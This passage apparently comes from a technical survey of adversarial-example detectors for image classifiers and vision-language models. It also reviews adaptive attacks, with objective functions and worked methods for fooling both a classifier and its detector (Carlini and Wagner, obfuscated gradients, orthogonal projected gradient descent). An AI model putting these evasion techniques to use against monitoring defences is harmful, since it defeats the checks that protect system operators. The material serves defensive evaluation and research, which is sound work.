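The most direct approach is to train a network to distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detector network to one layer of an image classifier, a 32-layer network that labelled 91.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They trained the classifier first and froze its weights. Then they used a single attack to make an adversarial copy of each of 45,000 training images, and trained the detector to output the probability p that an image was adversarial. The loss was −log p for an adversarial image and −log(1 − p) for an ordinary one.

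The detector worked best with activations from a middle layer for most attacks, but from a later layer for DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

On test sets that were half ordinary and half adversarial, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. Metzen and colleagues did not report detection and false alarm rates separately. With equal halves, 90% accuracy means that the detection rate is 80 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate. For example, the detector might catch 90% of adversarial inputs and flag 10% of ordinary ones. That is a clear signal, but few operators could tolerate so many false alarms.

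Metzen and colleagues repeated the test on ten classes from ImageNet. The detector's accuracy was at least 85%, except on a mild L2 attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack reached 78% on the mild version, so there was a signal that the first detector had not learned to use.

A detector's accuracy against other attacks depended heavily on the attack it was trained on. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the one-step attack was 89% accurate against that attack but only 61% accurate against the L2 version of DeepFool. One trained on the L∞ version of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate against all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool carried over poorly to other attacks. On both datasets, detectors carried over better from small input changes to larger ones than from large changes to smaller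 ones.

Metzen and colleagues concluded that each of these attacks produces similar changes, even though many different changes would fool the classifier, and that a detector can learn what those changes have in common. They expected an attack that produced more varied changes to be harder to detect.

### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues measured how crowded the space around an image's activations is. If φ(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, t is the label that the network predicts for x, and Xₜ is the set of training images with that label, the score is

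K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the images xᵢ in Xₜ

Each term is a Gaussian kernel, as in the two-sample tests, so training images with activations near those of x add the most. A dog should have many near neighbours among the training dogs, while a cat misclassified as a dog should have fewer. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. If σ is too small, the density consists of isolated spikes around the training images, and if it is too large, the density smooths over real gaps between them.

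The density needs only ordinary training images. Feinman and colleagues combined it with their dropout score through logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the two scores into a probability. They chose the weights using training images they had attacked with four methods, and tested the detector on the same four methods. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They did not report a detection rate at any fixed false alarm rate.

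Combining dropout uncertainty with density helps because the two scores fail on different attacks. When an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 continued well past the decision boundary, only 4% of the altered images had higher dropout uncertainty than their originals, but 99% had lower density. Density was less informative for the one-step attack, where it fell for only 70% of the images.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

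Two points can have equally crowded neighbourhoods with different shapes. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) gave an example in which an ordinary point and an adversarial one had the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. They proposed measuring how many dimensions the neighbours spread over.

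The dimension shows in how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points are scattered evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many of them. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many, and in m dimensions the factor is 2ᵐ. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates m from the distances r₁ to rₖ between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

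LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]⁻¹

With four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the estimate rises to 8.5 because the neighbours bunch up at the outer edge, as they do in high-dimensional spaces.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to score higher than real ones. Real images vary in relatively few directions, but an attack can change every pixel and so move an image in directions in which real images don't vary. The adversarial image's neighbours then tend to come from several groups, which together spread over more dimensions than any one group does.

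To build the detector, they took random batches of 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and made an adversarial copy and a copy with an equal amount of noise of each. At each layer, they measured every image's LID among the ordinary images in its batch, which gave 26 numbers per image for their CIFAR-10 network. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers to separate the adversarial images from the ordinary and noisy ones.

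Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, LID's area under the ROC curve was 0.99 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on SVHN. The combined density and dropout detector scored 0.95 on MNIST, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on SVHN in the same tests. LID's weakest results were on CIFAR-10, at 0.82 for the one-step attack and 0.83 for an iterative attack that stops as soon as the label changes.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested the score on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made against a different network, and found it ineffective. An attacker using such examples doesn't need to know anything about the detector, or even have access to the classifier.

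### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarised each class by a single point. Let f(x) be the activations of image x at some layer. The mean μ꜀ is the average of f(x) over the training images with label c. The covariance matrix Σ, computed over all classes together, records how widely each activation varies around its class mean and which activations vary together. The score is

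M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images vary less.

In this invented example, a layer has two activations, and the two classes, cats and dogs, have means of (0, 0) and (6, 2). In both classes, the activations have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. For a point that differs from a mean by a in the first activation and b in the second, the squared distance is (a − b)² + b². If the activations of each class follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, about 5% of its images have a squared distance above 6 from their own mean, so the detector rejects any input whose squared distance from both means is above 6.

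| Photograph | Activations | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (2, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 9 + 1 = 10 | accept as cat |
| Ordinary dog | (9, 3) | 36 + 9 = 45 | 4 + 1 = 5 | accept as dog |
| Altered cat | (5, −1) | 36 + 1 = 37 | 4 + 9 = 13 | reject |
| Altered cat, different attack | (7, 2) | 25 + 4 = 29 | 1 + 0 = 1 | accept as dog |

The ordinary dog and the first altered cat are both at a squared straight-line distance of 10 from the dog mean. The Mahalanobis distance separates them because dog activations often vary in the direction of the ordinary dog and rarely in the direction of the altered cat. The second altered cat evades detection because its activations are closer to the dog mean than the ordinary dog's are.

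Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for using Gaussians. If every class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the correct label probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax. They took this as a sign that a trained softmax network might have Gaussian activations. But a softmax doesn't imply Gaussian activations, since other distributions can lead to the same form. They also found that labelling test images by the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This shows that the classes are well separated, but it is little evidence about the outer edges of each class, where a detector has to set its threshold.

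Before scoring an image, the full detector moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises M. Lee and colleagues found that this made abnormal inputs easier to separate from ordinary ones. The detector also computes the score at several layers and adds the results, using weights from a logistic regression. They fitted the weights on a tenth of the test images, along with attacked versions, and kept the rest for evaluation.

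They tested two network designs on three datasets with four attacks. When the regression had been trained on the attack being tested, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.78 to almost 1. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, it was 0.96, while LID scored 0.82. Ma and colleagues had reported 0.99 for LID against an attack by the same two researchers on the same dataset, but with a different network. The gap shows that a single published figure is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a different classifier.

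The studies' results also differ on which layer works best. LID separated adversarial images best at the end of the network, while Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often did better than the last one, including against DeepFool. Combining several layers avoids the choice but requires a way to weight them.

### Distance scores for vision-language models

Several detectors from 2026 apply the same ideas to newer models. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture lies close to its own caption. They tried four scores: the average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours, kernel density, LID, and the Mahalanobis distance to a single overall mean. The neighbours came from random batches of 64 or 128 clean images. They set the thresholds, and the layer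 weights for LID, on 80% of a mixed set of clean and attacked images and tested on the other 20%, so each detector was tuned on the same attack it was tested on.

Neighbour distance detected attacks on CLIP almost perfectly. With an attack budget of 8 levels out of 255, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.997 on ImageNet, and a threshold that caught 95% of the attacked images wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones.

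ALBEF, another of the models, has extra layers that merge the image with the text. When the attack targeted the image part of ALBEF, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.999 on ImageNet. When the attack targeted the merged layers, that score fell to 0.81, and catching 95% of attacks meant flagging 65% of clean images. Neighbour distance fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Both scores are computed only from the output of the image part, and an attack on later layers can succeed without making that output unusual. On TCL, a similar model, neighbour distance scored 0.33 against the merged-layer attack on a set of captioned photographs, so attacked images were usually closer to their neighbours than clean ones were.

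Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also offer a proof that adversarial embeddings are, on average, further from random clean embeddings than clean ones are. They assume an attacker who makes the distribution of embeddings as different as possible from the clean one. The final theorem also requires every adversarial embedding to be more than three times as far from the clean data's manifold as any clean embedding. Real attackers only need a wrong answer, and the ALBEF results suggest they can get one without moving the image embedding that far.

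### Sparse-autoencoder features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images. A sparse autoencoder is an autoencoder whose internal code is long but almost entirely zeros. SAEgis applies one to the activations of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The code has 32,768 entries, called features, and only 64 are nonzero at a time. The autoencoder trains to reconstruct activations on 500,000 samples, without any attacks.

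SAEgis uses attacked images to choose which features to watch. The model splits each image into small pieces, called tokens. For every feature, SAEgis multiplies the highest activation in the image by ln(1 + n), where n is the number of tokens in which the feature is active. It averages this score separately over 100 attacked images and 800 clean ones, and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference between the two averages. At run time, it counts how many of the 256 are active per token, on average, and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that 98% of a separate set of 100 clean images fall below it. Because the set is so small, the two or three images with the highest counts largely determine the threshold.

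The best version of SAEgis averages the counts from three layers. The tests used three recent attacks, none adapted to SAEgis. When the features and the test images came from the same dataset, it caught 97% of attacked images on average, and 98% of the images it flagged were attacked. When they came from different datasets, it caught 96%, and 93% of the images it flagged were attacked.

The threshold worked less well on new kinds of images than these averages suggest. With features and a threshold taken from medical images, SAEgis caught all 100 attacked images in one set of ordinary photographs, but only 82% of its alarms were right. It must therefore have flagged about 22 of the 100 clean photographs, when the target was 2%. A simpler detector, which compared an image's activations at one layer with the averages for clean and attacked images, did much worse after a similar move from medical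 images to everyday photographs, flagging every clean image in two of the three attack settings.

Features from an early layer carried over best to a new attack. At the layer that passes the image to the language part of the model, SAEgis caught 95% of images from one attack when it had used that attack to choose its features, but only 35% when it had used an older attack. With features chosen using the older attack at the first vision layer, which responds mostly to edges and fine texture, it still caught 91%. This counts against the idea that detectors should read later layers because those encode meaning. The attacks had mostly texture in common, and each disturbed the later layers differently.

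### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that uses a classifier's activations depends on that classifier, so replacing the classifier usually means rebuilding the detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to reuse most of the detector instead. It takes activations from four stages of the classifier and compresses each stage into 128 numbers. It treats the four results as points in a graph, links similar points more strongly, and passes information between linked points. A small network then decides whether the input is adversarial. The whole detector is trained on ordinary images and adversarial versions of them made with projected gradient descent.

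For a new classifier, the graph part and the final network stay fixed. Only the compression step and a correction are trained. The correction moves the new classifier's numbers towards those the old classifier gives for the same image, within a strict size limit. It requires the old classifier to keep running alongside the new one, which adds computation for every input.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported no results for fixed attacks. Against informed attacks, the adapted detector had an average area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier and 0.30 for the old detector without adaptation. The unadapted detector scored well below chance, so activations that look suspicious in one network can look ordinary in another.

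### Wrong answers and unusual activations

The density and distance detectors assume that wrong answers coincide with unusual activations. Feinman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, saying that adversarial images lie off the manifold of real data. They also point out that density may fail to reveal an altered image that lies very close to images of the wrong class.

The assumption can fail in both directions, because a network can label an image correctly when its activations are unusual and incorrectly when they look normal. The network computes the label from the last hidden layer. If an attacker could make an image of a cat produce exactly the same activations in that layer as a real image of a dog, the network would label the cat "dog", and any score that reads only that layer would be the same for both images.

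Ordinary attacks already move images in this direction. Feinman and colleagues followed an iterative attack on several MNIST digits step by step. Each image's density among images of the true class fell while its density among those of the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the predicted label changed.

Two versions of the iterative attack help to separate the error from the unusual activations. One stops as soon as the label changes, while the other runs for a fixed number of steps. In Feinman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, both reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.6%, but the second changed the images more than four times as much. Ma and colleagues tested detectors against the same two versions. Kernel density alone scored 0.68 against the first and 0.99 against the second, and LID scored 0.83 and nearly 1. Both versions cause errors, so most of the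 difference in scores must come from how far the attack continued after it had succeeded.

### Which detectors depend on the attacks they have seen

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors of this kind in four steps. The detector computes a statistic at each layer, puts the statistics on a common scale, combines them into one score and compares the score with a threshold. Designers can use known attacks to develop any of these steps. Metzen and colleagues' network learns all of them from attacks. Kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance get their basic statistics from ordinary images, but the published detectors learned how to combine those statistics from attacks. SAEgis uses attacks to pick its features, and GeoDetect uses them to set its thresholds.

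Lee and colleagues measured how well detection works when the test attack differs from the training attack. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. The first number in each cell is for a logistic regression trained on the same attack used in the test, and the second is for one trained only on the one-step attack.

| Scores | Iterative attack | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
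|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and softmax confidence | 0.82, 0.16 | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.82, 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.78 | 0.96, 0.94 |

Mahalanobis distance scored highest in every comparison, but its score against DeepFool fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The 0.16 in the first row is far worse than guessing because the detector usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Ma and colleagues got an even lower result, 0.03, with the dropout score when they trained on the one-step attack and tested on the longer iterative attack. One-step examples tend to make the network less certain than clean images do, so the regression learned to associate uncertainty with attacks. The longer attack pushes images so far past the boundary that the network becomes more certain about them than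 about clean images. The 0.16 probably has a similar cause, since that detector also relied on the network's confidence.

Raghuram and colleagues avoid this by fitting their detector only to ordinary images. At each layer, it finds an image's nearest neighbours, counts their labels, and measures how unusual those counts are for an image with the predicted label. It also measures how well the counts fit each of the other labels, because an adversarial image started out in one of those classes. The operator sets the threshold by deciding what share of ordinary images the detector may reject. The detector can't learn the wrong direction from a particular attack, but it would still accept a wrong answer if the image's neighbours matched the predicted label at every layer.

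## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

A fixed attack stops once it has fooled the classifier. It is not designed to avoid whatever the detector measures, so its images often have side effects, such as grey pixels on a blank border or unusually high classifier confidence. Catching these images shows that one way of fooling the classifier has a recognisable side effect. A detector works as a defence only if every way of fooling the classifier has such a side effect, and an attacker who knows the detector will look for a way that avoids it.

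A defender can run the same search in advance. For an image x, the tester looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [label(x′) + flag(x′)]

The first term is the size of the change. The label term is a penalty that stays positive while the classifier gives the correct answer, and the flag term is a penalty that stays positive while the detector raises an alarm. The constant c sets the weight of both penalties relative to the size of the change. A fixed attack leaves out the flag term.

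The flag term depends on the detector. For kernel density, which scores an image by how crowded the space around its activations is, Carlini and Wagner used max(−log K(x′) − τ, 0), where K is the density and τ is the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is zero only when the altered image looks at least as typical as half the training set.

The test searches for the smallest change to an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Researchers call the size of this change the distortion. If the distortion is the same with the detector as without it, the detector adds no protection. The search may miss the smallest change, so the test can show that a detector is weak but can't prove that one is strong.

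### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first tried a fixed attack on each detector. If the detector caught it, they tried an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, then one with partial knowledge. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the fixed attack. The table gives average L2 distortions on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

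| Detector | Result against the fixed attack | Distortion without → with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" label | caught 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the pixels | caught 98% on MNIST | MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network reading activations | caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Late principal components of the image | worked on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | attack succeeds by changing only early components |
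| Classifier that sees only early principal components | no separate test | less than an ordinary undefended network needs |
| Principal components of activations | first stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | fixed attack was enough |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | missed batches of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | fixed attack was enough |
| Kernel density | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
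| Dropout uncertainty | caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10: about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| Blurring with a 3 by 3 average | corrected 80% of low-confidence examples | no increase |

A detector with a high detection rate can still be easy to evade. The one in the first row caught 98.5% of fixed attacks on MNIST, but an attacker who took it into account succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, the increase was under 5%.

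Carlini and Wagner attacked a classifier and a separate detector together by merging them into one classifier with eleven labels, the ten ordinary ones and "adversarial". If D is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image, and m is the largest of the ten ordinary logits, the eleventh logit is (D + 1)·m. When m = 8, D = 0.5 makes the eleventh logit 12, so the merged classifier labels the image "adversarial". D = −0.5 makes it 4, so the image gets an ordinary label. An attacker can then run an existing attack on the merged classifier, targeting any wrong label except "adversarial".

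The informed attack needed changes 34% larger to beat the detector network that reads activations than to fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner still couldn't tell the altered photographs from the originals by eye.

Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because the adversarial image had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases. It therefore looked more typical of the class it was wrongly assigned than the original did of its correct class. A threshold strict enough to reject the adversarial image would usually have rejected the original too.

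The classifier that sees only early principal components shows why the choice of baseline matters. With 25 components, fooling it took almost three times as much distortion as fooling the same network given all 784. But that network was simple, and an undefended convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, was both more accurate and harder to attack. When Carlini and Wagner added the same restriction to a convolutional network, it brought no gain.

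Dropout uncertainty was the strongest of the ten and the only one that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Even so, an L2 distortion of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is not large by the field's standards. Changing each of an image's 3,072 colour values by 8 levels out of 255, a common L∞ budget, gives an L2 distance of 1.74.

The MNIST results are weaker evidence against dropout and kernel density than they first appear. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that people begin to notice changes of 3.7 or 3.8, and Goodfellow's 4 and 9 were only 2.83 apart, so an attacker allowed that much distortion could sometimes turn one digit into another. The evidence against the trained detectors is much stronger, because the changes that beat them were barely larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

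### Combining weak detectors

If each detector catches something different, running several together might force the attacker to make larger changes. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this with three combinations. They started with 100 random test images per dataset and kept those the classifier had labelled correctly.

One combination was feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's predictions before and after reducing the image's colour depth and smoothing it. On MNIST, a successful attack needed an average distortion of 1.38 against the undefended classifier, 3.86 when images were reduced to black and white, and 4.76 against the full detector. Smoothing alone did not increase the distortion needed. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose from 0.21 without a defence to 0.60 against the full detector. The altered CIFAR-10 images had an average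 suspicion score of 0.17, lower than the 0.23 for unaltered images.

The MNIST attack is less conclusive. Its images had an average score of 0.21, below the threshold of 0.31. But the version of feature squeezing that Xu and colleagues later published used a threshold of 0.0029 on MNIST and would probably have caught most of them. On CIFAR-10 the later threshold was 1.14, far above the scores of the altered photographs.

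Another combination used one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits, and treated disagreement among them as a sign of attack. Warren He and colleagues found images that every relevant network gave the same wrong label. These images had 81% more distortion than was needed to fool a single network.

They also combined three detectors not designed to work together: a network applied to pixels, a network applied to activations, and a kernel density detector. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the distortion an attack needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, about 60%, and the changes remained invisible. This was more protection than most single detectors gave, but an attacker can evade all three by minimising whichever detector's score is highest at each step.

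### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

A detector can survive an informed attack because the attack is badly built. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout uncertainty detector used the eleven-label construction, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, dropout would have looked like a real obstacle to an informed attacker.

The dropout score depends on the network's probabilities rather than its logits, so no single value of c kept the scales of the two parts of the objective in balance. Carlini and Wagner then took several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. If the copies agree, the uncertainty is automatically low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

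Gradients can also be unusable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to this. They described three causes:

- A step such as rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong. The attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
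- The defence makes random choices, so a gradient from one run says little about the next. The attacker can average over many runs.
- The defence repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid differentiating through the loop.

They got past six of the seven completely and one partially.

Rounding probably affected the feature-squeezing results. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues needed a distortion of 0.95 to beat colour reduction alone but only 0.60 to beat the full detector. The full detector accepts an image only if the classifier's predictions barely change after squeezing, so almost any image that beats it must also beat colour reduction. The 0.95 figure therefore overstates the distortion needed to beat colour reduction. The attack on colour reduction ignored the rounding when computing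 gradients and relied on random restarts to find images that still fooled the classifier after rounding.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, the score that estimates how many dimensions an image's neighbours spread over, also looked robust because of a weak test. Ma and colleagues tried an attack designed to evade the score, found that it failed, and concluded that the score was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without using knowledge of the detector, with fixed attacks designed to produce high confidence in the wrong label. Ma and colleagues told Athalye's group that they had not meant the score as a defence.

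Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an attack is failing for technical reasons:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search is getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access. One defence of this kind kept 80% accuracy against its designers' full-access attack but only 67% against examples made on another network. A better attack reduced it to 30%.
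- Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where following the gradient finds none.
- A much larger budget does not produce many more successes.

The unlimited-budget check needs no knowledge of how the defence works. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose designers reported almost 40% accuracy at that budget and took their results as evidence that the gradients were sound. But the code took logarithms of values close to zero, which made the gradients unreliable. Removing that step and making a few other improvements to the attack cut accuracy at a much smaller budget from 57% to under 5%.

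### Better-tested detectors also failed

By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and greatly weakened every one. Four of the thirteen were image defences that could reject inputs.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's detector flags an image if random noise changes the gaps between its logits too much. They reported a detection rate of 71% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 levels, even against an attack that allowed for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the detector's score adds how easily noise changes the prediction to how confident the prediction is without noise. The score is therefore high both for attacks that make the smallest possible change, which leave images close to a decision boundary where noise matters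 a lot, and for attacks that push images as far as possible, which make the prediction overconfident.

Tramèr and colleagues solved this by aiming for ordinary logits instead of extreme ones. They picked an unaltered image of another class and changed the attacked image until its logits matched those of the unaltered one. The detector then caught 17% of the attacked images, and its stronger version, with ten sources of noise, caught 10%. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, the detector caught none, which is below its false alarm rate on ordinary images.

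Making an adversarial image's activations match those of another image is dangerous for most detectors that read activations, because a score computed from matching activations can't separate the two images. The same idea beat a classifier with a built-in detector on CIFAR-10 every time. It may be less effective against adversarially trained networks, whose inner layers are harder to manipulate.

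Another detector, by Hu and colleagues, combined a noise test with a count of how many steps an attack needs to change the image's label. Its designers tested it with an informed attack that added up four penalties but had an adjustable weight on only one, so one penalty could easily outweigh the rest. Their code also left out a standard step that keeps each change to the image the same size. Without it, the size of each change depended on the gradient, which ranged from about 1 down to 0.00001 depending on the network's confidence. At the low end, the attack barely changed the image. Two similar loss functions gave success rates of 8.5% and 32%, which suggested the attack was faulty, because such rates normally differ by a few points at most.

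Tramèr and colleagues used a much simpler attack. They made an adversarial image that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images.

The most durable of the four, by Yin and colleagues, trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples. If the classifier labels an input "dog", the system uses only the dog detector to accept or reject it. Yin and colleagues tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, but that score might belong to a class the classifier hadn't chosen. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. With false alarms at 5%, robust accuracy fell from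 30% to 11%. For a version that uses the detectors as the classifier, it fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Those last figures are probably close to the truth, because doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more point. The detectors also gave usable gradients, and the attack had no unnecessary parts that could have failed.

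### Spending the budget on the right target

An attack that adds the classifier and detector penalties together can waste its perturbation budget by lowering the detector's score more than necessary while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoided this by working on one goal at a time. Each step is designed to fool the classifier if it isn't yet giving the chosen wrong label, and to lower the detector's score otherwise.

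These steps can undo each other, since the change that best fools the classifier may also trigger the detector. A second version of the attack therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. Suppose an image has two pixels, the best direction for fooling the classifier is (3, 4), and the detector's score depends only on the second pixel. The attack then moves along (3, 0), which makes less progress against the classifier than the full step but, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

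Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the best result for each. They tried both versions of their attack on the first three detectors, but only the second version on the fourth, which takes about a second per image. An attack counts as successful only if it produces a randomly chosen wrong label and gets past the detector. Budgets are L∞ distances on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 levels out of 255.

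| Detector | Success in the original tests | Budget 0.01, 5% false alarms | Budget 0.031, 5% false alarms | Budget 0.031, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses that lure attackers into a recognisable change | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Network reading activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Comparison with a second network that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
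| Statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column shows that most attacks would still get through even if the operator threw away half of all ordinary images. The attacks also had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

The first three results come from the designers' own code or trained models. The evidence on neighbouring pixels is a little weaker, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final decision stage with a small neural network. They tested whether the pixel statistics could support a detector, but did not test the exact published system.

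No single attack was best in every case. Against the detector network that reads activations, at the smaller budget, the attack that removes conflicting parts succeeded only 37% of the time, while the simpler one succeeded 83% of the time. A tester who tried only the more sophisticated attack would have underestimated an attacker's success rate by more than half.

One response is to train the detector on attacks that take it into account. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to increase the detector's error and the defender changes the detector's weights to reduce it. Nobody can solve the game exactly, so training uses an iterative attack to approximate the attacker's best move. The strength of that attack limits how robust the detector can become. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences trained on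 weak attacks were less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

### What a sound test includes

The studies from 2017 to 2021 agree on most of what a designer should do:

- State the dataset, the distance measure, the budget and what the attacker knows, so that others can check the claim.
- Build an attack for this detector. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so surviving an old attack proves little.
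- Start with the simplest attack that targets the whole system, and add parts only if it fails. Check that a better value of its objective really means a better attack.
- Run it until more steps and restarts stop helping, and aim for each wrong label in turn. A slow attack still counts, because making an attacker wait ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the system more robust.
- Keep the worst result for each image across all attacks. If one attack fools half the images and another fools the other half, their average is 50%, but an attacker who tries both always wins.
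- Report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, preferably with the whole ROC curve.
- Use a harder dataset than MNIST, and release the code and the trained model. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code.
- Repeat the informed attack after every change to the detector.

A claim can also be implausible given what robust classifiers achieve, and checking that requires no attack at all.

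### Informed attacks on detectors from 2026

Recent papers still vary in how well they follow this advice. The tests of SAEgis, the sparse-autoencoder detector for vision-language models, included no attack adapted to it. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran informed attacks on GeoDetect, which measures how unusual an image's embedding is compared with those of clean images. Their attacker knows the model and the score but computes the score with different reference images from the defender's. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for attacks on the image encoder, using Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

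| Model | Neighbour distance, fixed → informed | Local intrinsic dimensionality, fixed → informed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 1.00 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 1.00 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.77 |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but their results for neighbour distance don't support this. Its scores fell from near-perfect to little better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL. On COCO, a second set of captioned photographs, it did somewhat better, scoring 0.68 to 0.74. Dimensionality did better overall, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on COCO, but in one case it ranked most attacked images as more ordinary than clean ones.

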